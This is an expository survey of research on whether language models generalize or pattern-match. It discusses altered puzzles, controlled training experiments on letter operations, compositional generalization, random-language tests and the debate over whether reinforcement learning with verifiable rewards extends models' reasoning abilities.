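To find out whether the models were unable to solve the easy problems or were misled by their wording, Malek and colleagues created a third version of 64 of them. It kept the logic of the easy puzzle and changed the setting. The chameleons became football fans: whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. These are some of the scores on that smaller set:

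| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting. If a model solves a problem about football fans but fails the same problem about chameleons, it has the means to solve it. Something about the chameleon version leads it to a wrong answer, most likely the resemblance to the original puzzle. Clearer wording may also have helped, since two of the models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the first drafts of the new versions.

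The bias explains only some of the results in the table. With the new setting, o1 still got 41 percent of these supposedly obvious problems wrong, though it did much better on the hard originals. Perhaps a puzzle about fans who switch teams still resembles the chameleon puzzle closely enough to mislead the model. Or perhaps o1 solved many of the originals from memory and is worse at problems of this kind than its score suggests, which would support the majority argument.

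### Unfamiliar rules and invented facts

A tester can also keep a problem's wording and change the rule for solving it. In ordinary arithmetic, 6 + 3 is 9. In base 7, where each place is worth seven times the one to its right, the answer is 12, meaning one seven and two units. Addition works the same way as in base 10, except that a column carries at seven instead of ten. Someone who learned only that 6 and 3 make 9 will wrongly answer 9.

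*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) used such sums to test distilled reasoning models, which are trained on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote. By default, the models mostly went straight to an answer without checking it. When the researchers made them reconsider their steps, for example by starting the reply with "Okay", performance rose by up to 60 percent. A single word can't teach a model base 7, so the models must already have been able to do many of the sums they got wrong. But reconsidering lowered their scores on simple questions about capital cities. The models' choice of approach was related to irrelevant words in the question and not to the structure of the problem, so that choice may itself have been a statistical bet.

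*MemoReason* tested the effect of changing facts instead of rules. *MemoReason* (2026) compares a model's answers to questions that involve real facts with its answers to ten versions of each question that involve fictitious ones. If familiar facts helped only by chance, the models should lose about as many answers in one direction as in the other. In fact, for all nine models, replacing real facts spoiled a right answer more often than the reverse:

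| Model | Right with real facts, wrong with fictitious | Right with fictitious facts, wrong with real |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 16.9% | 11.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Each percentage is a share of the questions that the model answered correctly in the first condition. For two of the nine models, the difference could be due to chance. When GPT-OSS answered a question correctly with real facts, it was also right about 92 percent of the time with invented ones, which it could not have memorised. Familiarity gave the models an advantage, but most of their correct answers didn't depend on it.

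Logic problems can reveal the same kind of influence. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the argument is invalid, as replacing roses with dogs shows. Psychologists call it a content effect when a solver judges an argument by how believable it is. Testers measure this by comparing the solver's answers on believable and unbelievable arguments of the same form. A solver can apparently follow the form if it does well on both, but it probably isn't doing so if it accepts whatever sounds true.

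The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. These differ from altered riddles, where the familiar answer is right for the original and the question contains everything needed to see that the new version requires another answer. A model that repeats a misconception may be following the most common text, but it may also have had no good evidence of the truth, and careful reasoning can't make up for a missing fact. Errors on such questions are therefore good evidence about shared errors in the training text but weaker evidence about whether a model can reason.

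### When models take time to think

If models lean towards familiar answers because they answer too quickly, extended reasoning should reduce that tendency. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 59.7 percent of the altered puzzles and GPT-4o solved 29.5 percent. o3 alone solved 48 puzzles, and GPT-4o alone solved 3. But these are different models, so o3's advantage could come from something other than its long chain of thought.

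A better test compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) did this with Claude, using altered versions of stories that test whether a reader can follow what a character believes. Claude did significantly better with reasoning on. Results on *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, were more mixed. Extended thinking raised the scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus by 20 points on questions whose answer is hidden in plain sight. But it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points on questions about negations and exceptions, and left Claude's unchanged. If each category has about 15 questions, as the scores suggest, the 13.3-point drop amounts to only two questions.

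In the most popular conflict problem of 2026, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. Walking makes sense for most errands that short, but here the user should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that models such as Gemini and DeepSeek tended to recommend walking. They then wrote 1,145 requests that hide something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting details. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in 23.8 percent.

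Those scores are weak evidence about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until a strong reasoning model failed them and kept the ones that exposed a failure. They say they designed the test to find weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are. A more useful result is that models did worse as the requests contained more distracting numbers, as we would expect if the numbers make a request look like an ordinary calculation.

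Wu and colleagues argue that the models have learned the relevant facts but fail to apply them. Their evidence comes from responses in which four models mentioned the impossibility but complied anyway. When the researchers pointed out the problem, or asked about the fact without the surrounding task, the models gave a good answer in over 90 percent of these cases. This is hardly surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The follow-up did not cover responses that never raised the problem, which made up 41.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, compared with 13.2 percent in which it mentioned the problem and complied.

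A second experiment provides somewhat better evidence for their view. Adding an instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised the scores of both models they tried it on, across the whole set of requests. However, the instruction also contains a hint, absent from the original request, that something may be wrong.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried a prompt that hints less at the answer. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car-wash question wrong in all 20 trials. When the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85 percent of the time. Adding facts about the car and where it was parked instead raised the score only to 30 percent. This is a single question with few trials, but the result makes sense, because once the model has written that the goal is to wash the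 car, "walk" is a less likely continuation.

People lean towards familiar answers too. Psychologists measure this with reflection tests, whose questions suggest an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports that on one reflection test, 41.1 percent of people's answers were the intuitive wrong one and 22.8 percent were other errors, so the intuitive answer accounted for nearly two thirds of their mistakes.

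We don't conclude that someone who says 10 cents instead of 5 can't do the sum, just as we don't conclude that people who called 798 odd can't tell odd from even. We should make the same allowance for a model that solves a version of the puzzle about football fans, or that corrects its base 7 sum when prompted to reconsider. But we shouldn't make it for a model that repeats the familiar answer however we reword the question and however long it has to think.

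## Tests outside the training data when that data is known

Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini's training text included the chameleon puzzle with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. If it did, a right answer could be recall. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model from scratch on data they have generated themselves, because they then know everything the model has seen. Such models are usually small and learn an artificial language, since a model that handles ordinary English needs more text than anyone could read.

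They can then make the test problems differ from the training problems in four main ways. Suppose a small model has learned arithmetic from two-step problems such as 52 + 31 − 8:

| Kind of shift | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer inputs | Few numbers end in 7 | All numbers end in 7 |
| Longer inputs | Numbers of up to three digits | Numbers of five digits |
| New combinations of known steps | Add twice, add then subtract, subtract then add | Subtract twice |
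| New rules | Only + and − | × |

Combining known steps can be unexpectedly hard. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) points out that when one function feeds into another, the first changes the inputs the second receives. In 5 − 9 − 2, for example, the second subtraction starts from a negative number, which may have been rare in that position in the training data.

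A new rule is a fair test only if the question explains it. A model that has never seen the sign "×" cannot know what it means, however well it reasons. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) accounts for this. Its functions are random tables, and the training data covers only part of each. One set of test problems uses new combinations of table entries the model has seen. A separate control set requires entries it has never seen, which nobody could work out.

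### Rotating and moving letters

In the best-known study of this kind, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 shifts each letter by 13 places, as in the cipher that GPT-4 had to decode. F2 moves the first letter to the end. A typical problem gives the string APPL and the labels F1 and F2. The model has to write the intermediate string, NCCY, with the remaining label, F2, and then the answer, CCYN.

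An exact match requires the intermediate step and the answer to be right. The models achieved this on the following shares of problems:

| Test problems | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar operation and one new one | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

In one version of the new-combination test, the models were trained on F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, then tested only on F2 F2. They always got the intermediate step right but almost always got the final answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models copied the most similar combination from training. Given APPL, for example, a model might correctly move the first letter to the end to get PPLA, but then shift each letter 13 places through the alphabet (F1) to get CCYN, instead of moving the first letter again (F2) to get PLAP.

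They attribute the rare successes to strings such as ANAN, for which both operations give NANA, so the wrong operation produces the right answer. This fits the figures, since 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006 percent, which rounds to 0.01.

Models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 did the opposite, getting every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. Rotating the letters and moving one of them give the same result in either order, so a model could repeat the steps it learned in training, writing NCCY where the question called for PPLA, and still arrive at CCYN. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the rotation with an operation that reverses the string, the order mattered. Models trained on one order then got no answers right in the other, so the earlier success didn't come from following the labels.

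Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on other lengths, with no exact matches on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ with F1 and F2, one model gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Models made similar errors when the number of operations changed. A model trained on F1 F1 was given AABD with a single F1. It produced the right answer, NNOQ, but then added a second step and finished with AABD.

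The researchers tested changes of format by inserting a meaningless token into the question, or by deleting or replacing a token. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and insertions reduced it the most. Some of these changes also alter the problem, which weakens the evidence. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves a three-letter string, which these models already couldn't handle, and deleting an operation label changes the right answer.

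After failing on new combinations of operations, the models quickly learned to handle them when those combinations made up about 0.015 percent of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But so few examples can't have shown the models the answer for most strings, so the models must have applied the new combinations to strings on which they had not seen them performed. This is a limited kind of generalization.

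### What the theorem permits

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem about how far performance can fall when test problems differ from training problems. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Δ, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common. If the loss on a problem is always between 0 and B, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

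test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. To simplify, we can count a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, so that B is 1, and assume that the model makes no training errors and n is very large. The theorem then puts the test error at no more than 2Δ. If a tenth of the test problems are of a wholly new kind and the rest are like the training problems, Δ is 0.1 and the error is at most 20 percent.

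This is an upper limit, so the error can rise as Δ rises but doesn't have to. When Δ reaches one half, the limit is 100 percent, which no model's error can exceed anyway. In the tests with new combinations, Δ is 1 because no test problem could have occurred in training, and the theorem limits the error to 200 percent. A program that performs both operations perfectly would have the same Δ and make no errors. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when losses can't be negative, but without it the limit for a new combination is still 100 percent.

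The theorem also has a problem in its last term. The proof treats the model as if it had been chosen before the training examples were seen. Suppose a lookup table stores the answers for its 1,000 randomly chosen training strings and answers every other string wrongly. Its training error is 0, and if the test strings come from the same distribution, Δ is 0 too. With δ at 0.05, the formula puts its test error below 4 percent, but the true error is over 99 percent. A correct version needs a term for how easily the model could have memorised its examples.

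According to a second theorem in an appendix, the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. But this only restates the theorem's assumption that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, so the case against the models depends on the experiments.

### Whether there was a rule to learn

We can learn very little from two of the three failures in the table. A model trained only on F1 F1 cannot infer what F2 does, and neither could a person who had seen the same examples.

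The new combination is a better test, because the models had seen both operations. But the training data is consistent with more than one rule. We naturally assume that the second label determines the second step, but a model could also learn to rotate the letters in the second step unless the labels are F1 followed by F2. This odd rule gives the right steps and answers for all three training combinations. For F2 F2, it gives the right first step but then CCYN instead of PLAP, and the researchers found this same pattern. Nothing in the training data would have penalised the model for learning this rule instead of ours.

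The other experiments leave even more room for such rules. If every training example has the labels F1 F2, the labels carry no information and a model can ignore them. If every string has four letters, "write four letters" works as well as "write as many letters as the question has". A person would probably choose the more general rule because people have seen many other lists of instructions and strings of many lengths, but these models had only the letters to learn from.

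The results show that training on a few fixed templates can produce a chain of thought that doesn't follow the question, which matters to anyone inclined to trust tidy steps. They don't show whether a model would still rely on templates after more varied training.

### Small models and large ones

Sean Goedecke replied to the study in a blog post, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* He objects that rotating letters is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. He adds that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to represent real reasoning models, and that the study doesn't compare its models with people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

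His first objection matters less if we are asking whether a model has an inference procedure. Carrying out instructions in a new order is a simple procedure of this kind, and a system that can't do it is seriously limited even if the task involves no choices. But he is right that the experiment reveals little about how reasoning models search and backtrack. The lack of a human comparison also matters, especially where the problem contains an unexplained label.

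The objection about size is only partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and found the same pattern throughout. They also fine-tuned two much larger models that already had ordinary pretraining, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, with 8 and 14 billion weights:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 100% | 100% |
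| New combination | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One or more new operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar combination, 5% noise | 32.30% | 9.96% |

These figures show that the behavior isn't limited to tiny models. They don't show how the same models would do without the fine-tuning, which took 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in total. That much training on a narrow task can make a model stop using abilities it otherwise has. A fairer test of the models' general ability would be to explain both operations in plain words and ask the models to apply F2 twice.

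### When models do generalize

Other controlled studies have produced better results. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) considers a model that has learned individual steps but has never seen the complete problem. For example, it has seen translations from English to French and from French to German, but none from English to German. Writing out the French first makes each step familiar, as writing the screenwriter's name did in the film questions.

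Their theorem limits the loss on the final answer by adding up the losses on the steps:

final loss ≤ (Bk / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here T is the number of steps, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i, k is the number of tokens per step and B is again the maximum loss. The idea behind the formula is that if a model gets each of 20 steps wrong once in 1,000 times, it can get the whole chain wrong at most about 20 times in 1,000, or 2 percent.

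This is another upper limit, but it can be small even when the training data contains no complete problem of the kind tested. The limit depends on how well the model handles the steps, and Liang and colleagues add a term for any difference between those steps and the ones in training. They also include a term for the model having learned from a finite sample, which addresses the difficulty with the lookup table.

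In experiments on symbol operations and school math problems, models trained to write out steps applied what they had learned from short chains to longer ones and to new combinations. On the symbol tasks, models trained without intermediate steps did not learn the underlying structure. The successful models also had to write down the current state, so that the text contained everything needed for the next step.

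This condition may explain why the letter models did so badly. A model that used only the current string and the remaining label, "PPLA, F2", would have a familiar kind of step to do, because it had already moved letters in strings such as NCCY. But the models could also see the original labels, F2 F2, and no training example had begun that way. The input would therefore be unfamiliar to a model that had learned to use the whole question.

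Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, investigated why earlier studies of new combinations had disagreed. They trained small models on sequences of up to six operations, either with the intermediate results or with only the final output. The earlier studies disagreed partly because different sequences can be equivalent to the same function.

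One of their operations keeps only the vowels in a string, and another returns its most frequent letter. For "banana", taking the vowels first and then the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order. For "pepper", the first order gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is "p". If most test strings are like "banana", a model can do well on a new order of operations by repeating what it learned for the old one.

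When Pruthi and colleagues removed such overlaps between training and test, the accuracy of models trained only on final outputs dropped to near zero. This weakens many earlier reports of success. The letter models that got every answer right on F2 F1 benefited from the same kind of overlap, since F1 F2 is the same function.

The other cause was coverage. With or without intermediate steps, models did worse the more the test put operations in positions or pairs that were rare in training. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up P_test · log(P_test / P_train) over the possibilities. Suppose the three training combinations for the letter models were equally common. F2 then came first in a third of the training examples but in all of the test examples, so the divergence for that position is log 3, or about 1.1. In the test, F2 also directly followed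 F2, which never happened in training, so the divergence for pairs is infinite.

In a task that applies two operations in sequence, every new combination is also a new pair. With three or more operations in sequence, a tester can hold out a sequence whose neighbouring pairs all occur elsewhere in training, which is a fairer test of whether the model can combine what it has learned. A larger set of operations to choose from also helps. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) uses four operations and trains on 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the operations in the two held-out pairs still appear in training alongside several others.

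*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a model on 16-line programs that assign values to variables. When the researchers left 10 percent of the combinations of variables and numbers out of training, the model did about as well as one that had seen them all. But its accuracy dropped sharply on programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The model had not memorised combinations, but its method didn't work for programs in general, which the researchers attribute to a heuristic tied to the 16-line format.

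Some models generalize only long after they have learned their training examples, a delay known as grokking. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports a similar delay in models that predict the results of actions in artificial worlds. In one world, some actions undo others, as a step left undoes a step right. When training included pairs of actions with the state between them hidden, the models correctly predicted at least 93 percent of unseen transitions. They had learned all the training transitions after 1,200 updates, but took about 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right.

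Hiding the state between two actions kept the models from writing out the intermediate step, so they had to combine the actions internally. The models learned some of the world's rules, but they never learned that repeating an action three, four or five times could lead back to the start, even when training included sequences of up to eight actions.

The delay also calls for caution in interpreting failures, because a researcher who stops training once a model has mastered its examples may stop before it generalizes. Zhao and colleagues trained their letter models for ten passes through the data. Nothing suggests that longer training would have changed their results, but perfect scores on the training combinations don't rule it out.

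### Languages drawn at random

Researchers usually cannot retrain a large commercial model from scratch to control its training data, but they can draw test problems at random from a large set, so that familiar problems are no more likely to be chosen than others. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) did this with very simple artificial languages in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*.

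Each language has the letters a, b and c and a hidden machine with three states. Each letter moves the machine to a state, possibly the same one, and each state outputs 0 or 1. One such machine adds up the letters, counting a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and outputs 1 when the total is divisible by 3. For the letters b, c, a, b, it outputs 0, 1, 1, 0. In one task, a model gets 30 letters with the first 29 outputs and has to predict the last output. In another, it gets 30 strings that belong to the language and has to complete a new one.

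The researchers compared language models with n-gram programs, which look for earlier places in the prompt where the same few characters occur and copy what came next. They also wrote a brute-force program that tries every three-state machine and keeps those that fit. For the language models, the table gives the better result from two prompts that didn't explain the hidden machine:

| Program or model | Predicting the last output | Completing a string |
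|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 2-gram | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.1% |

Every language model in the study did worse than the 4-gram program on both tasks. But their basic design, the transformer, is suited to the problem. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers trained on many such languages learned new ones from examples better than n-gram programs did. This again suggests that varied training matters.

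Claude's written explanations show that it was using a bundle of heuristics instead. On the machine that adds up letters, it often noticed that the letter a leaves the output unchanged, and that b or c turns a 1 into a 0. These rules settle about five ninths of cases, and Claude was right in 93.5 percent of those. In the rest, the last output is 0 and the next letter is b or c, so the answer depends on whether the hidden total leaves a remainder of 1 or 2. Claude was right in only 43.8 percent of these cases, which is no better than chance. In the 60 explanations that the researchers read, it never recognised that the machine was computing a sum.

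But when the prompt explained that the outputs came from a three-state machine and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's score for predicting the last output rose from 83.6 to 96.7 percent, level with brute-force search. Completing strings remained harder. GPT-5's best score on that task was 87.5 percent, with a prompt that described the machine as a house with coloured rooms, and the 4-gram program still did better.

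Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned "individual models of particular languages, but not a general theory of language". This is too strong for the prediction task, because GPT-5 improved once it was told what kind of rule to look for, and it could apply that information to languages that were probably not in its training data. It failed to work out the kind of rule from the examples alone. The brute-force program didn't have to, because it already assumed three states.

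The result also poses a problem for the majority argument. The n-gram programs bet only on statistics, by counting patterns in the prompt, and they beat the language models. If the models were good at betting on the most common pattern in the prompt, they should at least have matched these programs. Training on other text may have biased the models toward patterns that don't fit a random language.

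GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in the study, and Gupta and colleagues tested it on only 30 languages. OpenAI and other developers have released much stronger models since, so we can't tell from these scores whether current models still do worse than the 4-gram program. Repeating the prompts that don't explain the machine would be more informative than repeating those that do, because GPT-5 already matched brute-force search on the prediction task when given the explanation.

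## Reasoning models, new problems and long chains

A reasoning model learns partly from text it wrote itself. In the last part of its training, the model writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm makes the successful solutions more likely. If this training creates abilities that learning to predict text did not, the make-up of human text cannot fully explain why the model's answers are sound.

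### Learning from checked answers

In each round of this training, the developers give the model a problem whose answer they know, and the model writes several attempts, for example eight. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the problem asks for code, the program runs tests instead. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

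Over many rounds, the algorithm tries to maximise the average reward

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a problem, y is an attempt by the model with weights θ, and r is the reward for that attempt. The cross-entropy loss compares the model's predictions with what somebody wrote. This formula contains no such comparison, so an attempt can earn the full reward even if no person would have written it. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

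The method still depends heavily on what the model can already do. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains a success less than 1 percent of the time, and a batch without a success has no correct solution to reinforce.

### New ability or a sharper distribution

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To see why k matters, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 95 percent of attempts and never solves B.

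| Model | Attempts | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Base model | 256 | about 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 256 | about 100% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who gets one answer per question would much prefer the trained model. But the base model can solve both problems, and the trained model can no longer solve one of them.

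Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. They also found, in a very small sample of two competition problems, that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write.

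The earlier result about lists of common answers is a reason to distrust pass@k in mathematics. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same crossing of the curves in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

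This is good evidence that the base models could already write valid solutions, but it fits the majority argument less well. If a base model gives the right answer in 5 percent of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40 percent, lowering the temperature makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Training with a checker rewards the correct 5 percent, so the trained model gives the right answer even though it was not the base model's most common one.

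Concentrating a base model's probability without a checker tests the majority argument more closely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by sampling from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results. Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) points out, and the two methods can favour different answers. Suppose an answer begins with "Let" 60 percent of the time and "First" 40 percent of the time. "Let" leads to ten equally likely solutions and "First" to only one. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the opening word alone gives "Let" 69 percent. Doing the same to complete answers gives "First" 82 percent, because its single solution has a probability of 0.4 and each of the others only 0.06.

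Karan and Du report that their method, which uses no further training and no checker, matched a leading reinforcement learning algorithm in single-attempt accuracy and sometimes beat it. Taken alone, this result would be the best support for the majority argument, since it would mean that the outputs to which a base model assigns high probability are usually correct.

Newer work makes this doubtful. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) reports that existing sampling methods do not reach the power distribution but act as a search guided by likelihood. Training models to match the distribution properly brought modest gains that depended on the model, and drawing several answers and selecting one did as well or better. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) adds that repeated attempts can settle on a stable but wrong consensus, which pass@k cannot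 reveal because it measures only whether at least one attempt is correct.

Others dispute the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was beyond the base model. If its chance of success was 1 in 1,000, it would fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time, and a second batch of 256 attempts, with no further training, would include a success 23 percent of the time. A second experiment, which avoids much of this difficulty, restricted the training updates to the hardest problems and raised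 pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports an even clearer case, with a model that reads pictures of mazes. The base model never solved mazes with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10 percent of the mazes with two turns. If a model's true success rate on a maze were 10 percent, it would practically never fail 512 times in a row, so the difference is not due to luck in sampling.

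Longer training may matter too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 54.8 percent on logic puzzles and 14.7 percent on mathematics for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Both sides expect performance to improve, so these gains don't settle whether the model can solve anything new. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that training first concentrates probability on solutions that already work, which narrows the range of problems a model can solve. If training continues, probability can move to promising steps that were rare at first, which widens the range again.

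*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that helps reconcile the two positions. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical number of attempts to reveal that it can solve the problem. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time. This can be called sharpening, since the model could already do each step, but for any user it is a new ability because the complete solution was so improbable before. This doesn't mean that every gain arises this way, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear to what extent models learn completely new skills.

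### Harder, combined and unfamiliar mathematics

If reinforcement learning teaches a general method, the method should also work on problems the training did not include. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OMEGA* with problems generated by a program, so they could control exactly what the extra training covered. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it in three ways.

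The first test used harder problems of the same type, and the training often helped. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy started at 30 percent and rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty levels and by 53 points at higher ones. On finding greatest common divisors, the gains faded quickly. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6 to 10 percent, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 percent even after training on levels 1 to 4.

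In another test, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. It then had to combine the two skills to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. It usually improved at each skill but not at the combination.

The hardest kind of test needed a new approach. In training, the model counted the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it could do by going through the cases. In the test, it had to count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is impractical for a general n, but the answer can be found by subtraction. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Accuracy on most tests of this kind stayed near zero. On one,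 about the rank of a matrix, the model had done unusually well before training and did worse afterwards.

These results show that rewarding correct answers can strengthen a heuristic as easily as a general procedure. If going through the cases solves every training problem, the model gets no extra reward for looking further. The experiment resembles the one on rotated letters in this respect and has the same limits, since the model was small and each run used only 1,000 problems. We can't infer from it what a large model learns from varied problems over a much longer run.

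### The arithmetic of long chains

Reasoning models write long solutions, so rare slips can add up, as in the earlier example of a hundred steps. If the slips are independent and uncorrected, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step. For 1,000 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

A model that often completes 1,000 dependent steps must therefore either make very few errors or catch the ones it makes. If a model errs on 1 step in 100 but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9 percent per step, and its chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 to 37 percent.

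The formula also predicts that, whatever the value of p, the length a model completes 80 percent of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, those lengths are 223 and 693 steps. If tests on real tasks show a much wider gap, length alone does not explain the model's failures, and some tasks probably contain steps that are much harder than others.

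Repeated attempts can reduce errors within a chain if a majority vote decides each step. Suppose again that each attempt at a step is right 99 percent of the time. With one attempt per step, a chain of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds. With three independent attempts and a majority vote, a step goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the chain succeeds 74 percent of the time. With five attempts per step, it succeeds 99 percent of the time.

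As with Condorcet's voters, voting only works if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. A model whose carrying rule fails on certain sums will fail on them in all five attempts, and the wrong answer will win the vote. If voting keeps a long chain correct, that is therefore evidence that the model isn't relying on a heuristic that consistently fails on certain cases, at least for the kinds of step in the chain.

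*LEAD* (2026) describes a setup in which such voting would be easy to add. The researchers use two puzzles and put the best strategy for each in the prompt. In one version, the model sees only the current position and must write one move and the resulting position. A program then presents that position as a fresh problem. Success here would show that a model can reliably carry out a procedure, but not that it can find one or keep track of a long solution by itself.

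### The Illusion of Thinking

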